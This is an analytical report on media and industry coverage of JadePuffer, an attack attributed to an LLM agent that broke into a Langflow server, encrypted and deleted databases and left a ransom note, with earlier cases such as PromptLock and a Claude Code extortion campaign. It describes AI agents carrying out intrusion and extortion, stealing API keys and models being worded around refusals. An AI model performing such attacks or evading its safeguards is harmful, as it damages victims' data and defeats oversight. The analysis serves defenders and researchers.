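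Trend Micro gives a Nacos administrator more to act on than either Chinese item does. It tells administrators to replace the signing keys that come with the software, and it lists one of its product rules that covers the Nacos login bypass, though the list is partly advertising. It also tells investigators to treat an agent's comments about its own actions as unconfirmed.

The French AI school aivancity described the human's role accurately but misreported the attack as a Sysdig experiment. The English version of its article, *JadePuffer: The Day an AI Started Thinking Like an Attacker*, cites CyberScoop and explains that a person chose the victim and built the infrastructure. Yet it repeatedly calls the attack a "demonstration" conducted by Sysdig, and says that such demonstrations take place "in an experimental setting". Clark had reported a criminal attack on somebody else's production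 server.

### Country, source or date

Outlets that share a language often framed the story differently, which suggests that national outlook did not shape the framing. The Spanish-language site WWWhat's New said in a headline on 8 July that the attack had still needed a human, two days after Hipertextual had described a nightmare. In German, *Jadepuffer: Diese Ransomware wird von einem KI-Agenten ausgeführt*, an item on the financial news portal FinanzNachrichten.de, presented a new danger that researchers had "discovered", while The Decoder, a German outlet that publishes in English, asked who had confirmed it.

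The date explains more, but not everything. Nobody could have reported the interviews before 6 July, and writers who published that day in Europe or Asia may well have had no chance to read them. But Francesco Marino still wrote that the AI had done everything alone in *JADEPUFFER: un'AI ha condotto da sola un intero attacco ransomware*, published by the Italian magazine Digitalic five days later, on 11 July. He contrasted the attack with older ransomware, for which somebody had to choose the victim, so readers would naturally conclude that nobody had chosen this one. Marino worked from Sysdig's report and noticed that it did not explain where the database credentials came from, which he called "a hole in the reconstruction". Clark had by then told CyberScoop that a person had obtained them.

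The table lists the outlets whose sources are clear.

| Outlet | Date (July 2026) | Source | How it presents the "first" | Reports the human's part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIC's en la Web | 4 | The Next Web, Sysdig | Fact in headline, hedged in text | No |
| The News International | 5 | BleepingComputer | Fact in headline, attributed in text | No |
| Hipertextual (Erard) | 6 | BleepingComputer, Sysdig | Fact | No |
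| Punto Informatico | 6 | BleepingComputer, Sysdig | Fact | No |
| ThaiCERT | 6 | BleepingComputer | "Potentially" | No |
| InternetUA (Syzov) | 8 | TechCrunch | Attributed | Yes |
| Digitalic (Marino) | 11 | Sysdig | Fact in summary, attributed in text | No |
| Trend Micro (German) | undated | Sysdig | Fact | No |
| NSFOCUS | undated | BleepingComputer, Sysdig, a Chinese page | Both fact and attributed | No |
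| The Decoder | undated | Sysdig, Hackread | Fact in headline, attributed in text | No |
| aivancity | undated | Sysdig, CyberScoop | Reported as an earlier claim | Yes |

Whether an outlet reported the human's part depended on what its writer had read. The two outlets that reported it had used CyberScoop or TechCrunch, and none of the others credits either. WWWhat's New is a less clear case. It names The Next Web's second story as its source, but that story's headline includes "no human at the keyboard", so the WWWhat's New writer presumably learned about the human somewhere else.

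The source an outlet used does not explain how firmly it called JadePuffer a "first". ThaiCERT and Punto Informatico published on the same day and credited the same BleepingComputer story, but ThaiCERT wrote "potentially" and Punto Informatico stated the claim as fact. A public agency may have more reason to be careful than a news site competing for readers, but that is only a guess because the sample includes just one agency. The sample also has only one to three outlets per language, so it can't rule out a modest difference between countries.

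## The interviews that described the human's part

On 6 July, five days after Sysdig published its report, the security news site CyberScoop ran an interview in which Clark said, "A human still set up and pointed the operation." He said a human had also chosen a victim and provided the servers behind the attack, including the command-and-control server and a staging server for stolen data.

In the same interview, Clark still described the attack as "driven end-to-end by the model's own decision-making", and he contrasted it with earlier cases in which AI had only sped up individual steps. CyberScoop reported both points. It cautioned below the headline that the agent "didn't accomplish every step", and it paraphrased Clark as saying that a person was "still heavily involved".

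TechCrunch covered the interview the same day under the headline "The 'first' AI-run ransomware attack still needed a human", though it added that this did not contradict Sysdig's original claim. Strictly speaking, that was correct, because Clark had never written that nobody was behind the agent. But his report doesn't describe how anyone prepared the attack, so a reader could finish it without learning that a person had picked the target.

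CyberScoop's article doesn't explain how Sysdig knew about the human's tasks. Sysdig's recordings from the Langflow machine could not have captured anybody renting a server or deciding whom to attack. Clark may have been reasoning from how such attacks usually begin. When the host of the Microsoft podcast asked him in August whether agentic threat actors were people directing agents, Clark replied, "I think there's always a human behind it." He added that the world had not yet reached "Skynet", the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. It is sensible to assume a human was involved, and few people would suppose that the agent rented its own servers and sought a ransom unprompted, but Sysdig has published code and timestamps to support its claims about the agent and nothing comparable about the operator.

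### Who did which task

The table compares Clark's report with the CyberScoop article. The last column gives the most that the two together support.

| Task | Clark's report, 1 July | CyberScoop, 6 July | Done by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the victim | Not stated | A human, according to Clark | Human |
| Providing the servers | Lists two servers, but not who set them up | A human, according to Clark | Human |
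| Obtaining the database login | Origin "unknown" | A person, through an earlier compromise | Unknown |
| Breaking into the Langflow machine | "This operator" | An "AI-aided attack" | Unknown |
| Moving to the database server | Agent | Agent | Agent, with a login it already had |
| Repairing errors | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Encrypting and deleting data | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Delivering the ransom note | Agent, with a payment address of uncertain origin | Agent | Agent, but who supplied the contact and payment details is unknown |

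Sysdig has the programs that carried out the tasks marked as the agent's. But without the operator's instructions, nobody can tell whether the agent decided on its own to encrypt and delete the data or was told to.

Clark's statement that a human chose the victim most naturally refers to the database server, which was the real target. Nobody has explained how the attacker came to use the Langflow machine, and an automated search for vulnerable machines could have found it. Once inside the database, the agent seems to have chosen at least some of what to destroy, since its comments ranked the databases by expected return.

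Whether a person or the LLM carried out the break-in is less clear than most retellings suggest. Clark writes that "this operator" gained access through the Langflow flaw, and he first mentions the LLM when describing what happened "immediately after gaining execution". He also uses the name JadePuffer for both the person and the software, so it isn't clear from his wording who sent the first request. Scholes, writing for Expel, understood him to mean that the actor exploited the flaw and used an LLM for "the remainder". Silicon Canals, a technology news site, credited the agent with the break-in as well as what followed. The agent could certainly have broken in, because every later program reached the machine through the same flaw. But the flaw was old and well documented, so a person or a simple scanner could have done it too.

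Clark told CyberScoop that the staging server was "used for the stolen data", which implies that the attacker had stolen some. But in his report of 20 July, he repeated that Sysdig had found no evidence of data leaving the victim in the first attack. The operator may have set up a server for stolen data that never received any.

In the July report, Clark noted that the ransom note's contact email appeared in no threat database, victim forum or abuse report, and that the name of the table holding the note matched no known campaign, so the LLM could have made up the contact details. But the same email address later appeared in the ransomware program that JadePuffer brought to its second attack. An operator who reuses an address in a purpose-built program probably controls the mailbox, so a person may well have supplied the address from the start.

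The second attack doesn't settle the question of the Bitcoin address. Morin said on the Microsoft podcast that the two ransom notes contained the same crypto wallet, which had helped Sysdig link the attacks. But the second note, as Clark printed it, contains no wallet and tells victims to write to the email address for payment instructions. Morin was probably thinking of the email address, which Clark's report names as the strongest link between the attacks.

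### Where the database login came from

The most important open question about the human's part is where the database login came from. The encryption program that Clark printed connected with the administrator's login, and without that access the agent would have had a much harder time deleting whole databases.

Clark had called the login's origin unknown, but CyberScoop reported as fact that the credentials "were not lifted from the victim's environment", although Sysdig knew only that it hadn't seen this happen. The article then says this indicates that a person obtained them "through a prior compromise". That sentence isn't in quotation marks and doesn't name Clark, so it reads like the reporter's own inference, although Clark may have said something in the interview that prompted it.

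The inference is plausible but goes beyond the published evidence. If the agent did arrive with the login, a person could have stolen it in an earlier break-in, but could also have bought it from another criminal, found it in carelessly published code or guessed a weak password on a server open to the internet. An agent could also have collected it in an earlier session against another machine, without any person searching for it. Clark's report mentions sessions weeks apart, and most of the agents that Sysdig tracks steal credentials.

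In his second report, Clark writes that during the first attack JadePuffer took credentials from Langflow's own database before moving on, but he doesn't say that any of them gave access to the MySQL server. The origin of the MySQL login is therefore still unknown, though a human source seems likely.

Other writers soon attributed CyberScoop's inference to Sysdig. *Industry Alarmed as First Agentic AI Ransomware Attack Is Discovered* (McCann, 2026), an article on the business technology site UC Today, introduced it with "according to the researchers". Silicon Canals followed a sentence about Clark's explanation with the statement that the credentials came from an earlier compromise and "were handed to the operation".

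Several of these writers also confused the login with the way into the Langflow machine. ITPro reported that a human had "found the initial credentials to break in", and McCann concluded that the AI had not acquired "its initial access", but exploiting the Langflow flaw required no credentials. The mistake is understandable because the administrator's login did give access to the database server, whose owner suffered the damage. If the Langflow machine was a Sysdig decoy, as several facts suggest, the break-in that harmed a real victim depended on a login whose source nobody has established.

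### How far "end-to-end" holds

Clark's phrase "driven end-to-end" fits what Sysdig recorded from the first programs on the Langflow machine to the ransom note, with no sign of anyone typing in between.

But Clark applied it to a complete extortion operation, which starts earlier and ends later. Before the agent ran its first program, a person had chosen the victim and arranged the servers, and may have obtained the login. After the ransom note, somebody would normally answer the victim's emails, negotiate the price, collect the money and hand over a key, but Sysdig reported none of this.

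Morin said on the Microsoft podcast that ransomware usually takes "business savvy" to persuade a victim to pay, but that this was not the case here and "all you need is an LLM to run it for you". Sysdig has not reported that the agent negotiated with anyone or that the victim paid, so the case doesn't show whether an LLM can do the business side of extortion.

"End-to-end" is accurate for the technical execution, though Sysdig never saw the agent's instructions. It is misleading as a description of a complete extortion operation. Clark could have prevented most of the confusion with one sentence in the original report about what the operator had done.

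Clark came close to writing that sentence on 20 July, in the conclusion of his second report. He wrote that the first attack made clear that "a human can point an agent at an environment" and that an LLM can then carry out database extortion. This is a better summary than the original definition because it includes both the human's part and the LLM's. But it comes at the end of a long technical report, and in the opening paragraphs Clark still wrote that JadePuffer had "autonomously chained" the steps, without mentioning that anyone had pointed it at a target.

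On the podcast, Clark said that how attackers start their agents doesn't "really" matter. He is largely right for a defender watching a server, since the agent behaves the same way whoever launched it. It matters much more for estimating how many attacks one person could run, which depends on how long the preparation takes and how much of it they have to repeat for each victim.

At least one account also left the human out of Sysdig's term "agentic threat actor", which Clark applies to an operator equipped with an agent. *Jadepuffer the emergence of agentic AI in ransomware operations*, published by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, credits Sysdig with the term but defines it as "AI systems capable of independently conducting offensive cyber operations", which makes the software itself the attacker and doesn't require a person behind it.

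In November, Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools*, a report for the security company Bitdefender, described a later "hybrid" operation in which some parts showed signs of a human at the keyboard and others of an agent working in a loop. JadePuffer was not a hybrid in that sense, because the human's known work was preparing the attack, which an agent then carried out.

### The stolen model keys

CyberScoop's article also caused a misunderstanding about which AI had run the attack. CyberScoop reported that Sysdig had found evidence "that multiple models were used in the attack", and wrote in the next sentence that the agent "accessed keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini". These are API keys, which work like passwords and let a program use a company's AI model at the key owner's expense. Anyone reading both sentences would naturally conclude that the agent had run on models from all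 four providers.

*First Documented Agentic Ransomware Attack Logged by Sysdig*, a short summary from the code-storage firm Codekeeper, says the agent "tapped models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini". It names CyberScoop as its source. The summary is otherwise quite careful about autonomy, which it says "had limits worth noting", and it lists the human's tasks.

Clark corrected the misreading when he spoke to TechCrunch. According to Silicon Canals, he explained that the agent had stolen the keys and that they were not evidence of what powered it. His original report supports this explanation, because the agent was already active on the Langflow machine when it started looking for the keys.

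Clark doesn't report that this agent switched to a stolen key, though an agent could in principle do so once it had one. He mentions "LLMjacking", or running AI on somebody else's account, as a way for attackers to cut their costs to almost nothing. If the machine was a decoy, the keys may not have worked. Nothing he published supports the statement that several models took part, but Sysdig had a limited view of the operator's side, so that possibility can't be ruled out.

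Sysdig could not identify the model that the agent ran on. The mistaken claim that it used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could lead people to think those companies' safeguards had failed.

In his LinkedIn post, the Microsoft researcher Geoff McDonald guessed that the operator had probably used an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and modify) with its safety training removed. Silicon Canals also reported this guess. McDonald based it on his own tests, in which the leading companies' safeguards had mostly held up. Those tests are relevant, but they aren't evidence from this attack, and an attacker may have found a way of wording requests that McDonald had not tried.

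A remark by Clark on the podcast weakly suggests the opposite. He said that LLMs are more likely to refuse when someone asks them to be stealthy, so attackers have to be careful how they use them. He was speaking about LLMs in general, but if JadePuffer's operator had the same difficulty, the agent was running on a model that still had some of its safeguards, which would help explain why it was so noisy. Neither man's remark identifies the model.

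### Who took up the narrower account

UC Today was among the first to report the human's part. On 7 July, McCann wrote that early reports had described the operation as fully autonomous and that Sysdig had "since clarified" that a human was involved in key stages. His headline, like ITPro's, included the phrase "a catch". He also wrote that the agent had finished the technical work with "minimal further intervention", which is more cautious than Clark's claim that there was no further intervention.

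McCann then found some reassurance for businesses in the human's role, "as fully autonomous ransomware remains out of reach for now". The interview doesn't support that conclusion, because a person choosing the victim in this case doesn't show that an agent couldn't have done so. The operator may have preferred to pick the target, or may already have had a login for that server.

Silicon Canals was more critical of Sysdig and wrote that the "autonomy narrative unravels on closer inspection". It argued that if a human still has to select each victim, build "bespoke infrastructure" and secure a login, the bottleneck in ransomware has moved rather than disappeared. The challenge is fair but probably overstates the work each new victim would require. The internet address JadePuffer attacked from in the first case appears again in the second, so at least part of the infrastructure was reusable.

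The site also pointed out that companies selling AI security tools benefit when people believe in fully autonomous attacks, while AI developers benefit from the milder account. Sysdig belongs to the first group. Clark's statement to CyberScoop is somewhat more credible because he was playing down a claim that his employer had good commercial reasons to let stand.

The correction reached only part of the audience. The Next Web on 6 July and TechRadar on 8 July still ran headlines that left no role for a human. In a summary of Clark's report, the security training organisation SANS wrote that an AI agent had conducted "the entire operation" with "no human at the keyboard". The second phrase is defensible, but combined with the first it suggests that nobody was involved.

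Campus Technology called the attack "fully autonomous" in its July headline. Its 31 August article on a monthly threat report by the security company NCC Group, *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026), made the more modest claim that JadePuffer could carry out "large parts" of an attack on its own, without a human "controlling every step". That wording is consistent with the fact that a person chose the victim and set up the servers.

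## What security analysts made of the evidence

Most of the security professionals who commented on the JadePuffer attack in July accepted Sysdig's account and went straight to what companies should do about it. Aaron Walton, a threat intelligence specialist at Expel, was more concerned with how people were retelling the story. In a statement that Scholes published on 6 July, he complained that many second-hand reports focused only on the LLM and overlooked the operator, who seemed unskilled. He feared that people would blame AI for what criminals did with it and come to believe such attacks choose their own targets. Clark told CyberScoop the same day that a human had chosen the victim, which supported Walton's last point.

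The table lists the views of Walton and nine other specialists. Information Security Buzz quoted Sherlock, Marpet, Krell and Murata, and ITPro quoted Eliyahu and Vincent. Barney and Obadiaru spoke to Muncaster (2026) for *AI Autopsy*, a 15 July article on the site Assured Intelligence. Renfrow appears in that article and in Muncaster's story for Infosecurity Magazine.

| Specialist | Employer | Main point |
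|---|---|---|
| Aaron Walton | Expel | Reports forgot the human operator, who looked like an amateur |
| Heath Renfrow | Fenix24 | Defenders lose response time, and the outcome matters more than whether the attacker used AI |
| Jim Sherlock | ProCircular | Forgotten systems become worth attacking |
| Josh Marpet | Finite State | The attack was to be expected, and ransomware that nobody controls may follow |
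| Jacob Krell | Suzu Labs | The agent handled every phase without a human operator |
| Noelle Murata | Xcape | Incident response that depends on people is obsolete |
| Roey Eliyahu | Salt Security | Defenders have seconds to react |
| Sally Vincent | Exabeam | AI makes it faster to exploit unpatched systems |
| Shane Barney | Keeper Security | Companies should check now what credentials they hold and what those can reach |
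| Andrew Obadiaru | Cobalt | Companies should plan for a much shorter attack |

### How much time defenders lose

Renfrow argued that if an agent can do in minutes what took an experienced operator several hours, defenders lose time at every stage from detection to recovery. Renfrow was right to make this conditional, because Sysdig has not published how long the whole attack took or an estimate of how long a person would have needed.

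Eliyahu went much further and told ITPro that the time between the first warning and serious damage "is now measured in seconds, not hours". He seems to have based this on the 31-second login repair, which was one small step. Morin, who works for Sysdig and might be expected to stress the danger, was calmer. On the Microsoft podcast she called the extortion phase's half hour "a time scale that we can work with". Clark added that LLMs are "kind of slow in some ways" and noisy, because they try one wrong path after another, which gives defenders more to detect.

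A half-hour attack could still finish before many security teams respond. Brandefense's *Agentic Ransomware* (2026), an analysis by a company that monitors its customers' internet-facing systems, estimates that even well-staffed teams typically take from 30 minutes to several hours to detect an intrusion, check the alert and authorise a response. It compares this with a controlled simulation in which an agent went from break-in to data theft in about 25 minutes. But Brandefense also cites a criminal intrusion from 2025, before agents of this kind, in which the attackers moved beyond the first machine within 62 seconds, so skilled people could already carry out individual steps very quickly. An agent's advantage may lie more in working without breaks and attacking many victims at once, though a single recorded attack can't show how well an agent would handle many victims.

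Sherlock argued that once an agent can exploit old flaws "for pennies", attacking neglected systems that no human operator would have bothered with becomes worthwhile. The neglected database server in this case fits his description, but a person chose it as the target, and Sysdig did not report what the attack cost.

Truesec, another security company, thought the use of AI in the attack was "more of an evolution than a revolution". Some ransomware groups that specialise in small victims were automating their attacks with scripts long before AI became common. They rely on having many victims and can stay profitable even when many attacks fail. This is a useful corrective to Murata's claim that the attack made conventional incident response "completely obsolete". In the same statement, Murata also said that basic security hygiene remains an effective barrier.

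Renfrow also advised companies not to focus solely on whether an attacker is "AI-powered", because the stolen credentials and damaged data are the same either way. That is good advice for a company deciding what to fix, but it doesn't settle whether Sysdig was right about who or what was making the decisions.

### Whether a person was steering

Even if a program's style shows that an LLM wrote it, a person may still have been directing the attack. Clark has a reasonable answer to this objection. On the podcast, he called the volume and pace of the activity "indirect" evidence and gave more weight to the planted text, which an LLM had to read and understand before the intruder could act on it.

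The planted text shows only that an LLM read it. Many agent programs can ask a person to approve each command before it runs, and an agent set up that way would still have passed Sysdig's test. The steps in the login repair came 12, 19 and 11 seconds apart, which is far too little time for a person to work out the fix but enough to approve a command. Approving more than 600 programs would be tedious, so this probably isn't what happened, but Clark's evidence is much stronger against a person working out the steps than against a person supervising the agent.

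The difference affects the story of the lost encryption key, which an operator who was watching could have copied.

Clark also cited the marker that the agent wrote before it began the ransomware phase, which he interpreted as the agent "signaling readiness to proceed". He doesn't say who or what would have received the signal, and it could as easily have been a person waiting to approve the next phase as another program.

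Brandefense judges autonomy more systematically, listing four properties of an agentic attack with a question to test each. It concludes that JadePuffer had all four, but Sysdig's published evidence supports a more mixed result.

| Property | Brandefense's question | What Sysdig's evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed reasoning | If one planned step is missing, does the attack continue by another route? | Partly: the agent gave up on the forged login token and used other routes, but its instructions may have listed them |
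| Adaptation | Does the agent correct itself after a failure? | Yes, several times |
| Autonomy across phases | Could the operator have predicted which systems the agent would attack? | Only in part: a human had chosen the victim, though the agent seems to have ranked the databases itself |
| Continuous operation | Does the timing show human pauses? | Unclear: Clark published a detailed timeline for one short sequence only |

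Brandefense's mistake on the third property is the most serious. It says the agent discovered its target during the operation, but Clark's report describes the database server as the intended target and doesn't say how the agent learned of it. Brandefense published its analysis on 10 September, two months after Clark stated that a human had chosen the victim.

Krell's comment has a similar problem. After ruling out a human operator, he gave an example in which a person still runs a search. He pointed out that any attacker can use a public search engine for internet-connected devices to get a list of vulnerable machines in seconds.

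### Whether anyone has confirmed the attack

The Decoder pointed out in July that Sysdig's account lacked outside confirmation, and that had not changed by the autumn. In a note at the top of its article, last updated on 18 October, Brandefense says that the account comes from a single vendor's research team and that no government agency or independent authority has confirmed it. US authorities have confirmed the Langflow flaw, but that doesn't confirm Sysdig's account. Brandefense doesn't describe how it looked for confirmation, so its note is good evidence that none was widely known but weaker evidence that none existed.

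Confirmation might never come, for ordinary reasons. Sysdig did not name the victim, and a company that has lost its production data has little to gain from announcing it. But Clark published the attacker's server addresses, the contact email and the name of the table that held the ransom note. Other security companies could search their own records for these, and a match would be a second source.

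At least one company, the security monitoring vendor UVCyber, said in an advisory that it would search for signs of the attacker. It planned to tell its customers the results "through secure channels", so any findings may never become public.

Elliot Volkman, the host of Microsoft's podcast, described the case carefully. He introduced it as "the, or maybe a, first documented case", and the show notes call it "one of the first". He asked good questions but offered no Microsoft observations of the attack, so the episode is a weaker endorsement than it might seem from a company that sees far more attacks than most.

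Muncaster's article opens with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which had announced plans on 7 July to defend critical systems with agentic AI. According to Muncaster, the agency warned that attackers will "soon" be able to carry out fully autonomous intrusions from start to finish. The agency was still describing such attacks as a future threat six days after Sysdig's report. Its warning neither confirms the JadePuffer case nor casts doubt on it.

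### How repetition came to look like confirmation

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security guidance, has gone furthest in treating news coverage as proof. Its draft paper *JadePuffer: Anatomy of the First Autonomous Agentic Ransomware Campaign* (2026) says that reporting from BleepingComputer, Security Affairs, The Register, The Hacker News and the OECD's incident database has "corroborated" Sysdig's disclosure.

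At least four of those five lead back to Sysdig:

- BleepingComputer attributed the claim to Sysdig's researchers.
- Security Affairs retold Clark's report and quoted it at length.
- The Register quoted Clark's blog post, as the excerpt in Slashdot's *AI Agent Executes 'First' End-To-End Ransomware Attack* shows.
- The OECD's entry is an AI-generated summary based on news coverage.

None of the four had a separate view of the attack, so they corroborate only that Sysdig made the claim.

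The Alliance's paper, which was open for public comment until 8 August, has a factual problem. It says the attacker "pivoted through weakly protected object storage" to reach the database server, which suggests that the file store supplied the way in. Clark reported that the agent found credentials in the file store, but he never linked them to the database. The paper's description of an agent working "without human supervision at the tactical level" is better than its title, because it leaves room for a person who chose the victim and set the goal.

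The Alliance also publishes rapid research notes, which it labels as made with AI assistance and not officially reviewed. Readers who know the Alliance for its formal guidance could easily overestimate the notes' authority.

Other organisations repeated the claim in formats that look like independent records. WatchGuard, a network security company, lists JadePuffer in its ransomware tracker alongside ransomware that other researchers have examined. Its entry says the attacker acted "without human intervention" and deployed ransomware "across the network", although Clark reported encryption on one database server. WatchGuard does say that most of what is known comes from Sysdig's research. ThaiCERT also named its source, BleepingComputer, but its notice is two steps away from the evidence and carries the authority of a national agency.

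UVCyber classed JadePuffer as an "Agentic Threat Actor", capitalizing the term as if it were an established category. Sysdig had introduced the label to its readers only about a month before its JadePuffer report. When several companies use the same new term, they can appear to have each examined the attacker and reached the same conclusion.

ZeroFox, which also sells threat intelligence, expressed more confidence than Sysdig had. ZeroFox's *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats* says attackers have "almost certainly" crossed a threshold with the first documented operation of this kind. Clark had written only "we assess". ZeroFox itself had tracked only a growing trade in malicious chatbots and stolen AI credentials, which makes such an attack more plausible but is not evidence of what happened on the database server.

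Even Brandefense, which warned readers about relying on one source, added details that are not in Clark's report. It attributes a Langflow version number to the report, which gives none. It also prints a scheduled task that would download and run new commands from the attacker's server, while the task in Clark's report only contacted that server. Brandefense labels its examples of the agent's comments an "illustrative reconstruction", but a reader skimming the article could mistake them for captured evidence.

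### What the companies sell

Sysdig has a commercial interest in the story. In August 2025, it launched what it called "the industry's first agentic cloud security platform" (Sysdig, 2025), and eleven months later it announced the first agentic ransomware. Clark's report recommends "runtime threat detection", which Sysdig sells. The page also advertises a subscription to the company's detection rules and ends with an invitation to try its products.

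In Sysdig's defence, most of Clark's advice doesn't depend on buying anything from it. Five of his seven recommendations concern updating Langflow, moving secrets off exposed machines, securing Nacos, protecting administrator accounts and restricting outgoing connections. He also published facts that a report written purely as marketing would probably have left out because they weaken the headline claim, including the unknown origin of the login and the two explanations for the Bitcoin address.

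Morin's comments to Muncaster are closer to a sales argument. She said the Langflow machine "held" keys for several AI providers, cloud credentials, cryptocurrency wallets and database settings "all in one place", and that AI infrastructure had become one of the richest stores of credentials that organisations own. Clark had made the weaker claim that the agent searched for all these things. If the machine was a decoy, Sysdig had decided what was on it, and its contents are little evidence of what real companies keep on theirs.

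The outside commentators have commercial interests too. Fenix24 helps companies recover from attacks, and Renfrow urged companies to prove they can recover. Cobalt sells penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses, and Obadiaru put it first in his list of standards that AI applications should meet. Their advice may still be sound, since people often work for companies that sell what they believe in.

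Brandefense is less convincing when it ties the case to its product. It argues that everything that made the attack possible was visible from the internet, where its scans would have found it: the outdated Langflow, the default signing key in Nacos and the default password on the file store. The Langflow example is fair. But Nacos seems to have used a custom key, and the agent reached the file store through internal addresses that an outside scan would probably have missed. A scan also wouldn't have revealed that somebody already had the administrator's login.

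These interests are a good reason to ask Sysdig for its logs, but they aren't evidence that Clark got the facts wrong, and none of the sceptics has produced any.

### Ransomware or plain destruction

The attack was arguably not ransomware, since the victim could not have recovered the data by paying. The result was much the same as that of a "wiper", the security term for software that simply destroys data. Brandefense concluded that the first generation of agentic ransomware is "a destructive tool" that may or may not collect payment. On the podcast, Morin called the attack "pretty much successful, albeit messy", which is accurate if success means destroying the data.

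Commentators disagreed about why the key was lost. Walton blamed the operator for letting the LLM encrypt a system without making sure it stored the key. Truesec called it "a critical mistake for a serious ransomware operator". Morin told Muncaster that the loss was "not by human design choice, but just incidentally by the LLM". The summary at the top of Muncaster's article reversed her meaning, saying that JadePuffer "autonomously decided" to make the encryption unrecoverable.

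Morin may well be right that this was an accident, but without seeing the agent's instructions she could not know that no human intended it. The summary's version is the least likely of the four, since Clark quotes no comment showing that the agent chose to make recovery impossible.

The best argument for keeping the word "ransomware" is that the attacker demanded a ransom and the agent returned to correct the note.

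Losing the key might also matter less to this kind of criminal than Truesec's verdict suggests. Clark compared the note with those from earlier mass attacks on MySQL databases, in which the same contact addresses appear across thousands of victims. An operator working at that scale can make money from the few victims who pay before anyone discovers that the data is gone. There is no evidence that JadePuffer's operator planned this, but the loss of the key doesn't rule out a real attempt at extortion.

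The most accurate short description of the attack would be "attempted extortion that destroyed the data." Only backups would have helped the victim, and the practical lesson is Morin's, that an attack like this is a problem of keeping the business running.

### The payment address and the amateur operator

Walton argued that the operator was an amateur, citing the unsaved key and the payment details. The Expel article's summary wrongly says there was "no bitcoin address for extortion". Clark's report prints one in both the ransom note and its list of evidence.

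Walton's statement was that the operators "didn't provide their bitcoin address". The summary dropped the word "their", which made the claim false, because the note did include an address. Walton may have meant that the address belonged to somebody else. That is one of Clark's two explanations, so on this reading Walton was treating an open question as settled.

Brandefense also assumes that the address was hallucinated. It reports both explanations, but then refers to "the hallucinated address" and says that a human operator would not have made this error. It also says the payment scheme failed "either way". That doesn't follow, because if the operator controlled the wallet, a payment would have arrived as intended, even though the victim would have got nothing for it.

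If the LLM did invent the address, the operator was careless, which would be consistent with Sysdig's claim. It would suggest that nobody checked the note before the agent delivered it, as one would expect if the agent was working alone. It would also fit Clark's argument that an agent lets people with little expertise run such attacks. Walton and Clark disagree less than the headline on Expel's article implies.

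A made-up address could also mean that somebody was testing the agent and never expected to be paid. A critic on social media suspected hype and role-play. Neither idea fits well with Clark's account, in which the database server belonged to a third party and the agent deleted entire production databases. But people do test criminal tools on real victims, so this could still have been a trial run.

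The second attack makes a one-off test less likely, because an operator who returned with the same email address and a purpose-built ransomware program probably hoped to be paid. On the podcast, Clark called the program a new strain and suspected that the attackers had used AI to build it, but said he couldn't tell. It is harder to say whether the operator was an amateur, because a careless professional and a beginner with a capable agent could have left the same traces.

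## Whether it was the first: earlier cases of AI in extortion and intrusion

Clark's July report does not compare JadePuffer with any earlier attack that used AI. Over the previous year, the security company ESET, the AI company Anthropic and Sysdig itself had each announced a case as new in some way. Whether JadePuffer was a "first" depends on how it differs from those cases.

### PromptLock

In late August 2025, ESET (2025) announced "the first known AI-powered ransomware", which it named PromptLock. Its researchers had found the program on VirusTotal, a website that checks uploaded files for malware, but had not seen it used in an attack.

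Ordinary ransomware contains finished code for finding and encrypting files. PromptLock instead contained plain-language instructions, which it sent to a freely available OpenAI model. The model then wrote the code, and PromptLock ran it.

The program came from New York University's Tandon School of Engineering. Md Raz, a doctoral student there, said in CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed 'PromptLock'* that his team had uploaded it to VirusTotal during final testing, and that ESET found it there without knowing its origin. According to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, the team had not clearly marked the upload as academic work. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, ESET learned where the program came from two days after its announcement. ESET updated its own page on 3 September,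 accepting that PromptLock was a proof of concept but maintaining that it was still the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

ESET's mistake was smaller than some later accounts suggest. Its press release of 27 August called PromptLock a proof of concept, although iTnews later wrote that ESET had taken the files for working ransomware made by criminals. Some of the confusion came from reporters. *First Known AI-Powered Ransomware Found By Security Researchers* (Witts, 2025), a story for Expert Insights, described PromptLock as "in the wild", meaning circulating outside a laboratory. The Hacker News (2025) and Infosecurity Magazine later added updates about its academic origin. Raz told CyberScoop that the "in the wild" label had "really made coverage widespread".

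*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that examines a machine, picks out valuable files, attacks them and writes a ransom note. In the laboratory, it did much of what Sysdig later reported from a real attack. In one test on a simulated company server, the larger of its two models identified nine of ten sensitive files, chose to encrypt them and did so. The model refused to write code that would display the files' contents, but the program continued and produced a less personal note.

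The smaller model, which ESET found PromptLock using, was much less reliable, writing correct encryption code in only one of the eight cases where the encryption ran. Raz and colleagues thought most of the errors could be worked around but that a few might make files unrecoverable. JadePuffer's victim faced the same outcome because nobody appears to have kept the encryption key.

The prototype had a narrower job than JadePuffer's agent. The researchers assumed that an attacker had already broken into the machine, and the program did not spread to other machines. It also went through its stages in an order the researchers had programmed, while JadePuffer's agent may have had more freedom.

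Raz and colleagues used the phrase "end-to-end", as Clark did, and wrote that the program worked "without human involvement". Unlike Clark in July, they also stated that a human attacker gains access and launches the program before giving up control.

### The extortion of 17 organisations

Anthropic published a case with real victims in the same week as ESET's announcement. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described a criminal who had used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, government bodies and emergency services. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, collected passwords, moved through networks and sorted the stolen data. It then used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands started at $75,000 and occasionally exceeded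 $500,000.

The criminal threatened to publish the victims' data but did not encrypt it. SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* obscured this by reporting that Claude Code had performed every activity the NYU prototype was built for, which would include encryption. Anthropic's report also covers a separate case, in which a criminal used Claude to develop ransomware and sell it to others. AI had therefore helped to write encryption programs for criminals by August 2025, but Claude did not break into networks in that case.

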